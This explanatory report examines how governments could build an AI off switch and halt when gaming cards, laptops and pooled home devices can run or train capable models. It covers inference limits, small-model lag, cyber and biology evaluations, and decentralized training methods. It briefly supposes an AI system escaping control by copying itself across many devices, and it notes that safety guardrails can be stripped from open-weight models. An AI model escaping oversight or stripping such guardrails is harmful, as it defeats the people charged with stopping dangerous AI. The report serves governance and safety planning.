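# Designing an off switch for AI compute when consumer hardware can run dangerous workloads

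## What an AI off switch is and why it was designed for data centres

An AI off switch is the technical, legal and institutional ability to restrict or stop dangerous AI activity. In a halt, governments use that ability to temporarily stop a defined set of AI activities. A government that thinks a halt is premature may still want to be able to order one, and the switch could take years to build.

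In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) define an off switch as the infrastructure for shutting down sufficiently dangerous AI projects worldwide. They define a halt as a "coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment", which lasts as long as safety requires, possibly decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began to turn from technical safety research towards policy in 2023. They expect a halt to have up to three stages: an emergency response to some acute danger (which, with luck, may not be needed), a pause of months to years, and then a long moratorium under which narrow systems, in medicine for example, could carry on. The switch might also have levels, so that an authority could stop some activities but not others.

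Barnett and Scher want a halt because they think that AI much more capable than people would, by default, escape human control and probably cause human extinction. Someone who rejects that argument could still want the switch, because the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Scher assume that a halt is politically and technically feasible, and they list both assumptions among the points on which readers may disagree.

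Consumer hardware bears on the technical assumption. It means devices sold to the public: gaming graphics cards, laptops, desktops, consoles and phones. Barnett and Scher list roughly 400 research questions, including how an off switch could work "in a world where consumer hardware can be used for dangerous AI activities". They give the question one line, under the broader problem of deciding which computers would need monitoring during a halt, and propose no design.

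### Training a model and running it

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. A training program feeds the network many examples and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce errors in its output. The resulting numbers are the model's *weights*. A finished model is in practice a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

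*Training* builds a model. *Post-training* adapts an existing model, for instance by training it further on a narrow set of examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding answers that human graders prefer. *Inference* is running the model, which happens whenever someone types a question into a chatbot. All three use *compute*, which means both the chips and the amount of arithmetic they perform. That arithmetic is measured in *FLOPs*, each of which is one operation on numbers with a fractional part.

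The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The standard yardstick for hardware is the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Figures in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) put its speed at 990 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one H100 would take about 320 years to reach the EU's threshold. Ten thousand would take twelve days, or somewhat longer in practice, since chips seldom run at full speed. Training such a model from scratch therefore requires thousands of chips working closely together, which in practice has meant a data centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

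Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives this as one reason control may become harder over time. Existing rules do little about running models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of how AI rules treat inference, the EU's threshold imposes duties on training but not on inference, and the US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP did the same until the government revoked it.

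How much this gap matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can log what users ask, refuse some requests and withdraw the model altogether. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, so its developer permanently gives up those powers. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can run them where no one monitors the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the safeguards are also easier to remove.

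### Why control starts with the chips

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for governing compute because of four properties of AI chips. Large collections of chips are easy to detect, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and very few firms make them. Suppliers can also withhold chips from buyers, whereas nobody can withhold an algorithm once it is public. *Keep the Future Human*, which proposes a halt, also starts from hardware because software spreads easily across borders.

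The fourth property is that only a few firms can make advanced chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Each machine prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If Anyone Builds It predicts that a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. A coalition that could inspect a handful of firms would therefore control the flow of new chips.

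Chips already in use are harder to deal with, but large data centres are difficult to hide. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses as much as a small city. Such a site needs heavy transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. If Anyone Builds It considers whether a government could hide one inside Cheyenne Mountain, the American military complex in Colorado, whose diesel generators could probably power about 10,000 advanced chips. A long training run there would burn roughly one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would burn twenty. Foreign intelligence services would have a good chance of noticing.

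Inspectors can recognise a data centre by its server racks and cooling equipment. If they also know how many chips it holds and how long the chips have run, they can work out the maximum amount of training that could have happened there. Most halt proposals limit training first because compute can be counted in this way. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, centres on limiting the scale of training and restricting some research.

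Proponents of this argument state the conditions it depends on. If Anyone Builds It bases its confidence about detection on the premise that a cutting-edge model needs more than 100,000 chips, and ties its assessment to the algorithms of August 2025. The supply chain could also become less concentrated. MIRI's *Summary* of its research agenda, from April 2026, describes control through chips as very promising while production stays concentrated, but much less so if production expands before governments act.

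Proponents' comparison of AI chips with ordinary machines has a further weakness. The same If Anyone Builds It page describes AI chips as tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than standard computers, but the standard computer in that comparison is a consumer CPU, the general-purpose processor of a PC, not a gaming graphics card. Deep learning took off around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began to train networks on graphics chips, as Sastry and colleagues recount. The wide gap between an H100 and a CPU is therefore little help in judging the consumer hardware most likely to matter.

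### Leaving consumer computers out

The designers of these schemes deliberately left out consumer devices. Sastry and colleagues recommend that compute governance exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute, to protect privacy and avoid needless control. The reporting scheme described by the UN Scientific Advisory Board would at first cover only large training runs, to spare smaller organisations the burden. MIRI set its draft treaty's registration threshold at sixteen H100s' worth of chips, to keep ordinary individuals from ever crossing it by accident. If dangerous work needs a data centre, a halt doesn't have to affect people's laptops, which makes it far easier to defend in a free country.

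In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", in which world leaders act only after AI has become very capable and has done substantial harm. Governments then deal with the emergency and place the world's AI compute under monitoring. The researchers hope to exempt consumer computers, but the exemption may fail if sufficiently advanced models have already spread, or if dangerous AI activities have come to need very little compute, for example because algorithms have improved a great deal.

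Part of the first condition is already met, since capable open-weight models are in circulation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper largely sympathetic to open release, describes how organisations without AI chips download smaller versions of these models, run them on conventional servers and adapt them locally. The same access lets users remove the safety guardrails, and the paper treats the benefit and the risk as inseparable. It is still unclear whether the models now in circulation are "sufficiently advanced", and Barnett and colleagues set no level. In the earlier agenda, Barnett and Scher suggest some tests for deciding which models should not spread, including whether a model speeds up AI research fivefold and whether its open release would make an off switch impossible, though the second test largely restates the question.

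Current AI capabilities already give some reason for concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A company can maintain these safeguards on its own servers, but not on computers it doesn't control.

The evidence on the second condition supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Some of that drop came from cheaper and more efficient chips, so the figure does not show that the necessary hardware shrank by the same factor. *Beyond Training* reports four ways, identified by the researchers Pistillo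 and Villalobos, to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or spend unusually large amounts of compute at inference. The first three build on models that someone else has already trained, so the two conditions are connected: each capable model that spreads lowers the compute that the next developer needs.

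Barnett and Scher think the trend could reverse during a halt. Useful ideas may become harder to find, the remaining ones may be beyond what human researchers can discover unaided, and people working illegally may lack the resources to test them. Years of secret research could also leave public knowledge far behind the state of the art. These are conjectures, and all of them assume that governments restrict research as well as chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, therefore argues that a durable halt would have to address compute, algorithms and data together, so that progress in one does not undo the limits on another. The Last-minute Wake-up plan already includes a ban on relevant algorithmic research and limits on the release of the most capable models, both of which help keep the exemption workable.

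If the exemption for consumer hardware fails anyway, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett and colleagues, lists an intervention called "Monitor or restrict consumer compute". It would limit sales of devices such as personal computers and gaming graphics cards, and might require monitoring on certain hardware. Barnett and colleagues rate its technological readiness Low, meaning that no working prototype exists and important aspects remain undefined. They rate data centre monitoring and limits on the release of open models High, meaning no technological hurdles, and a ban on algorithmic research Medium. The measures that would preserve the exemption are thus closer to ready than the one that would replace it. The ratings are preliminary estimates from July 2025, and MIRI itself, on its page for the workshop paper, calls the ideas "relatively nascent".

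A halt that covered consumer hardware would have to address three dangers. One person may misuse a model on a device at home, for instance to prepare a biological weapon or a cyberattack, with no company able to refuse. Many devices connected over the ordinary internet may pool their compute to train a model that none of them could train alone. An AI system outside human control may also run copies of itself on many devices. Barnett and colleagues doubt that a shutdown is even technically feasible in this last case.

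## What a single consumer device can run

How much harm one person could do with a model at home depends partly on which models a home device can run. The main limits are how much memory the device has and how quickly its processor can read it. Arithmetic speed, which training thresholds are based on, matters much less once a model is trained.

### Memory limits the size of the model

A model's weights take up this much memory:

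bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Parameters are the individual weights. Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per weight. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB of memory, twice what the largest gaming card holds. *Quantization* shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scaling number for each group, which stretches the sixteen values over that group's range. The 32-billion-parameter model then needs 16 GB but loses some accuracy.

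The device also needs working memory for a cache of intermediate results, which a language model keeps for every *token* (a word or part of a word) it has read or written so far. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the total memory needed on gaming cards by allowing 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit weights, about 7 GB for a cache covering 8,000 tokens, and about 2 GB for other software needs. On those assumptions, a 24 GB card can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card can hold one of about 40 billion. Models that reason at length before answering can produce 20,000 tokens at a time, which increases the cache to about 16 GB. By the same formula, the 32 GB card then has room for only about 25 billion parameters.

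Model files are often larger than the simple formula implies, because "4-bit" formats tend to keep some weights at higher precision. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B, one of the most popular small models of 2026, would take 13.5 GB at exactly 4 bits per weight. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports that the weights actually take around 17 GB.

Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a more compressed version of the same Qwen model, which restricts each weight to three values. The file is 7.2 GB, small enough for a 12 GB card, and on an RTX 3090 the model generated text 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version. On Bartlett's own test of routing requests, it got 12 of 47 cases right, against 19 for the 4-bit version, and the whole difference came from a single field. One person's test on 47 cases is weak evidence, but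 it suggests that extreme compression can badly damage one skill without making the model useless.

### Bandwidth limits the speed

To write one token, a processor has to fetch every weight the model uses from memory, and it performs only about two operations with each. An RTX 5090, the top gaming card, can do 209.5 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format, according to the specifications that Nvidia publishes. At that rate the 64 billion operations for one token of a 32-billion-parameter model take 0.3 milliseconds. Fetching 16 GB of weights at the card's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second takes about 9 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. The ceiling on speed is therefore:

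tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For this model on this card, 1,792 ÷ 16 gives 112 tokens per second, far faster than anyone reads. The table uses the same calculation for the 17 GB Qwen file and applies Epoch AI's memory formula to each card. The last row is a workstation card, with memory and bandwidth figures from Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*.

| Card | Memory | Bandwidth | Largest model at 4 bits | Ceiling for Qwen 3.8 27B |
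|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 960 GB/s | about 12 billion parameters | does not fit |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | about 27 billion | 55 tokens/s |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | about 27 billion | 59 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | about 40 billion | 105 tokens/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1,800 GB/s | about 160 billion | 105 tokens/s |

An older card can be better for this purpose than a newer one. The RTX 3090 is two generations older than the RTX 5080, yet it can run a model that does not fit in the RTX 5080's memory.

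The ceiling applies when a device generates one token at a time for one user. Software that serves many requests at once fetches the weights once for all of them, and some models, including Qwen 3.8 27B, can predict several tokens ahead. Both methods yield more than one token per fetch. Bad software can slow a device down. When Tom's Hardware ran Qwen on an RTX 5090 with llama.cpp, a popular free program, and used the model's full context of 262,000 tokens, the first token took roughly 30 minutes to appear. The testers concluded that something in the program was broken.

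### Mixture-of-experts models

The calculation so far assumes a *dense* model, which uses all its weights for every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay in memory. The memory a model needs is therefore determined by its total parameters, and its speed by its *active* parameters, the ones it uses for a given token.

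Inkling 2 Mini, released in 2026, has 26 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits it needs about 13 GB of memory but reads only 1.5 GB per token, so its maximum speed on an RTX 3090 would be over 600 tokens per second, compared with about 70 for a dense model of the same size. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports around 200 tokens per second in practice on two of these cards.

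This design matters most for machines without a fast graphics card. A laptop with 32 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 100 GB per second could run a dense 26-billion-parameter model at 8 tokens per second at most, which is very slow for a model that reasons at length. The same laptop could run a model built like Inkling at up to 67 tokens per second. As more developers adopt the design, models of a size that was practical only on gaming cards become usable on ordinary computers with enough memory.

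The largest open-weight models are still far too large for a gaming card. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model take up about 500 GB, enough to fill sixteen RTX 5090s. Six RTX PRO 6000s would hold them with some room to spare and draw 3.6 kilowatts at full load, about as much as an electric oven. In some desktops, all the processors share one pool of memory. Apple introduced a Mac Studio with up to 512 GB in 2025. The weights would leave almost no memory on one for the cache and operating system, but two linked together would have ample room.

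Speed is less of an obstacle than size. If the trillion-parameter model activates 32 billion parameters per token, it reads 16 GB per token, the same as the dense 32-billion-parameter model. At a bandwidth of 800 GB per second, roughly that of the large Mac Studio, it could generate up to 50 tokens per second. Splitting the layers between two machines that run in turn doubles the memory but doesn't change that limit. Such equipment costs far more than a games console, but a small company or a determined individual could buy it and fit it under a desk.

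A device can also run a model too large for its memory by leaving most of the weights on a storage drive and fetching them as needed, but this is slow. With a drive that reads 7 GB per second, each token of the trillion-parameter model would take over two seconds, and a 20,000-token answer would take about thirteen hours. That is too slow for conversation and most automated work, but someone who wanted the answer to a single question might be willing to wait.

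### How far small models trail the frontier

Fitting a model on a card is of little interest unless the model is any good. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any kind, using data up to August 2025. For each period it took the leading card of the time, the RTX 4090 and later the RTX 5090, and admitted models of up to 28 and 40 billion parameters respectively. It then fitted a straight line through the best scores of each group over time and took the average distance between the lines as the lag. On four measures the small models trailed by between 6 and 12 months:

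- 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests
- 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects
- 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions
- 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers

As an example of this lag, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond. OpenAI's o1, a frontier model from December 2024, had scored 75%.

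The measures overlap, since the composite index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and the one that relies on human judgement gives the longest lag. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. One example in its data is consistent with this. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, small enough for a recent phone, scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of October 2024, which scored 60%. On MMLU-Pro, however, Hunyuan scored 52% and Claude 77%. Tuning might explain the difference, but a small model also has less room to store facts, which would hurt it more on a broad exam.

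Some of Epoch AI's choices tend to understate what a consumer card can run. It excluded models that fit only with extreme compression. It also required all of a model's weights to fit on the card, which put mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage. On LM Arena, the small models were also improving faster than frontier models, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The same passage describes open models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people. That overstates what the measurement showed, because most personal computers do not contain the best gaming card on the market. Epoch AI priced that card, the RTX 5090, at under $2,500, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU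 now costs at least $5,000* reports double that. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found in November 2026 that graphics cards in general had become 35% more expensive in three months. High prices slow the spread of new cards but do not remove those already in people's homes. Older cards also remain cheap. Bartlett found a median price of $300 across 107 sales of used RTX 3060s, which usually have 12 GB of memory.

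The evidence from late 2026 does not establish whether the lag has held since August 2025. Qwen 3.8 27B and Inkling 2 Mini are among the strongest small models of late 2026, and both fit on a 24 GB card at 4 bits. Inkling beats Qwen on most published coding benchmarks, but Botmonster Tech reports that it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test of real coding work because it read the code without editing any files. Epoch AI had warned about this kind of gap between benchmarks and use. These results compare small models only with each other, and measuring the lag requires comparing them with dated frontier models. It would still be reasonable to plan on the assumption that small models trail frontier models by about a year or less on benchmarks.

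### Cyberattacks

A model's performance on science questions, even if it matches last year's frontier, does not establish whether the model is dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested for harmful capability more directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

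AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The easiest suited a technically minded novice, and the hardest an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. AISI also had models attack simulated networks from start to finish on their own. One, a corporate network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than its results on the short tasks would suggest.

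AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might not succeed against a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and their safeguards hardly interfered with the testing.

Neither of these models is likely to fit on a gaming card. AISI gives no parameter counts, but DeepSeek's earlier V3 had 671 billion parameters, which would take more than 330 GB at 4 bits. Its successor would have to be about a seventeenth of that size to fit on an RTX 5090. The estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to open-weight models on suitable hardware, which may include the clusters of workstations described above. The lag for a single gaming card on cyber tasks is presumably longer, but AISI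 did not measure it.

AISI says the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, and cautions that its estimate does not predict when open models will match them. A later joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 among open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 was still much worse than the leading American models at attacking software.

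For now, someone who wants to misuse a large open-weight model has little reason to run it at home. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a simulated network. At the developers' advertised prices, using all of them would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A home system writing 50 tokens per second would need over three weeks to write 100 million tokens, although many of the tokens an agent uses are text it reads, which it processes faster. If a halt led governments to close or monitor the data centres that rent out these models, privately owned hardware would be the main way left to run them, and its limits would matter much more.

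### Biological weapons

It is an open question whether a model's advice helps someone do the physical work of making a biological weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial on this. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a series of procedures that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

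The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three, which is not a significant difference. With AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it, but this difference fell just short of significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

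This result is somewhat reassuring, but less than it first appears. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, a modest hindrance, to 2.62. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes, and its participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

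Results were quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on answering biology questions and writing code for biological problems. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. Models evidently supply much of the knowledge that novices lack, but the laboratory trial suggests that lack of knowledge was not the only thing holding novices back, at least in the summer of 2025.

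Because the trial used older models, it is a poor guide to the frontier of late 2026 but a better guide to consumer devices. If Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months has held, the models that fit on a gaming card in late 2026 should score at least as well on general benchmarks as those the participants used. The trial therefore roughly indicates that such a card could offer a novice in the laboratory a benefit that is probably modest, though a large one is not ruled out. The indication is rough because a small model may contain less knowledge of virology than its benchmark scores imply, and because nobody in the trial used a small local model.

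Of the two dangers, cyberattacks are the more immediate reason to worry about home devices. They take place entirely on computers, so the model can carry out steps itself instead of guiding someone through them.

### Adapting a model on one device

Post-training on a single device is practical within limits, and memory is again the tightest of them. Standard training stores each weight along with the correction computed from the latest examples and running averages of past corrections. These take around 16 bytes per parameter, so a 32 GB card can fully train a model of only about 2 billion parameters. A common shortcut freezes the original weights in 4-bit form and trains a small set of added weights, often less than 1% of the total. With this method, a card can adapt a model not much smaller than the largest it can run.

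Training uses more of a card's computing capacity than generating text does, because the processor handles many tokens each time it fetches the weights. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, the length of about eighty novels, would therefore take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. An RTX 5090 could do that in a little over two hours at full speed, or within a working day at a realistic speed. This kind of fine-tuning can give a model a new style, a specialist vocabulary or a narrow skill, and it can change which requests the model will accept.

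Training by trial and error is slower because the model has to write many answers to practice problems. A program or another model then scores the answers, and the training reinforces the good ones. An RTX 5090 running Qwen 3.8 27B would take about three weeks to write 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, one at a time. Writing many in parallel would be considerably faster, but each answer needs its own cache, and the card has little memory left over.

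A single consumer device cannot train a frontier model from scratch. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of the speed of an H100 in the same 16-bit format, and it would need about 1,500 years at full speed to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

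## What pooled consumer devices can train and run

One consumer device cannot train a frontier model, but many together might. Someone could buy gaming cards in bulk and install them in one building, or link devices in their owners' homes over the internet. The difference matters for a halt because a building full of gaming cards is effectively a data centre.

### Gaming cards in one building

American export controls restrict sales of the best data-centre chips to China but largely exempt gaming cards. In 2024 Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated how much computing power Chinese buyers could accumulate through this gap by 2035. The paper, *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, sets out three scenarios. In the baseline, buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking tighter controls. In a "massive investment" scenario,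 they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. Grunewald calls this scenario implausible and treats it as an upper bound. In an "improved enforcement" scenario, buyers have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some cards.

A well-funded buyer could gather hundreds of thousands or millions of gaming cards over ten years, though better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. The study estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. Even so, the stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to supply the compute that IAPS expected GPT-5 to need, but it would not keep up with frontier AI development.

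Frontier developers now have far more computing power than when IAPS published the study. At that time, they typically trained leading models on tens of thousands of data-centre chips. By the end of 2025, the largest single sites held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI computing capacity sold by then at about 20 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's share at 1.7 million. A million RTX 5090s would have the rated speed of about 210,000 H100s, or about 1% of the world total.

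Gaming cards have also lost most of their advantage over data-centre chips in performance per dollar. IAPS found that they cost less than a tenth as much and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. At $5,000, an RTX 5090 costs about a sixth as much as an H100 did in mid-2025 and has about a fifth of its speed.

IAPS argued that whether China would want a stockpile of gaming cards depends mainly on the alternatives. Huawei made only a few hundred thousand advanced AI chips in 2025, according to US estimates cited in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*. That shortage makes gaming cards more attractive. But in January 2026 the US government issued rules as part of a plan to sell China certain AI chips. The rules require chipmakers to verify who their customers are, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian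 Surveillance State*. A buyer who can get data-centre chips legally has less reason to stockpile gaming cards.

A stockpile that falls short of the frontier could still do a lot of training. At 30% of their rated speed, 100,000 RTX 5090s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in under three weeks. They would also be hard to hide. Each card draws up to 575 watts, so the cards alone would need about 58 megawatts, and they use nearly four times as much electricity as H100s for the same arithmetic. The methods for finding data centres should work at least as well on a building full of gaming cards. The main risk is that a halt would copy the wording of the export controls, which exempt cards that are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers", and so miss the stockpile.

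### Training over home internet connections

Training can also be spread over many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes training by one organisation across many sites from training by many contributors who pool their own machines. The first kind can be enormous, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* illustrates a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen data centres. Consumer devices matter for the second kind, where the main obstacle is the speed of contributors' internet connections.

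In the simplest form of joint training, every machine holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. At each step, it computes a correction for every weight, called a *gradient*. The machines average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, the gradient is 20 GB. A data centre can complete a whole training step in under a second, but sending the gradient once over a 100 Mbit/s internet connection takes about 27 minutes. Over a run of 100,000 steps, each machine would spend five years sending gradients.

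Low-communication training avoids most of this by letting the copies differ for a while:

1. Every machine starts with the same weights.
2. Each one trains alone for many steps on its own examples.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find its total change.
4. It compresses this change and sends it to the others.
5. The machines average the changes, update the shared weights and begin another round.

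Researchers at Google DeepMind demonstrated the method, called DiLoCo, in 2023. They found that machines could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. If the machines training the 10-billion-parameter model exchange changes every 500 steps, at 4 bits per weight, each machine sends 5 GB at a time, which takes just under 7 minutes. The full run needs 200 exchanges, so the total sending time falls from five years to about 22 hours. Ordinary home connections are somewhat slower and would roughly double the time. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives average upload speeds of 57 Mbit/s in the United States and 47 in China.

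Stronger compression is possible because most of the changes are small. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each machine divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. This averages 0.22 bits per weight, about 146 times less than a standard 32-bit gradient. Each machine saves the changes it did not send and adds them to the next round, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. With this compression, the 10-billion-parameter model's update would take 22 seconds to send.

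The copies still drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI reports that eight copies need about 1.5 times as much compute as one to reach the same performance. Extending the trend to 10,000 copies gives about six times as much. That is a long extrapolation, though Rahman also finds in simulations that large runs over ordinary connections look feasible but lose efficiency as the number of sites grows.

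Memory is a bigger problem for consumer devices. Low-communication training in this form requires each participant to hold the whole model and the data structures used to train it, which take up around 160 GB for 10 billion parameters. Splitting the model's layers across a group of gaming cards avoids this requirement. Each card processes its own layers and passes the intermediate results to the next card, which is called *pipeline parallelism*. The cards then have to communicate constantly, but communication grows more slowly than computation as models get wider. Doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between cards and quadruples the arithmetic. Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, found a way to compress the intermediate results about a hundredfold.

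### What decentralized runs have produced

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 run in which volunteers trained a small model together on consumer hardware in 22 days. The same job would have taken a server with eight data-centre chips over three months. Jointly trained models have since become much larger, but the largest runs have used data-centre chips.

| Model | Completed | Parameters | Training compute | Hardware |
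|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | up to 112 H100s at 14 sites |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | at least eight B200 data-centre chips per participant |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | mostly consumer graphics cards |

INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, shows that the worked example above is realistic. Its sites trained independently for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. The largest run of 2025 was probably Consilience 40B, from Nous Research. Lidin and colleagues list 1.2 trillion tokens for it, which implies about 3 × 10²³ FLOP at 6 operations per parameter per token. The model they tested scored 24% on MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%.

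Covenant-72B did far better, with 67% on the same exam. Anyone with the right hardware could join its training without approval. To guard against useless or malicious contributions, a program applied a sample of the updates and checked whether the model's errors fell, and participants earned rewards for useful work. Lidin and colleagues describe the run as the largest of its kind. But each participant's eight B200s amount to an expensive data-centre server, so the run is evidence about joining up scattered servers rather than home computers.

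Pluralis-8B is the best evidence of what pooled consumer hardware can train. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics cards, helped train the model over 40 days. The system divided the model into seven stages and kept several machines on each, so that work could continue when one dropped out. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The model's error during training stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data centre, and the network was 63% as efficient as H100s at converting rated computing power into training.

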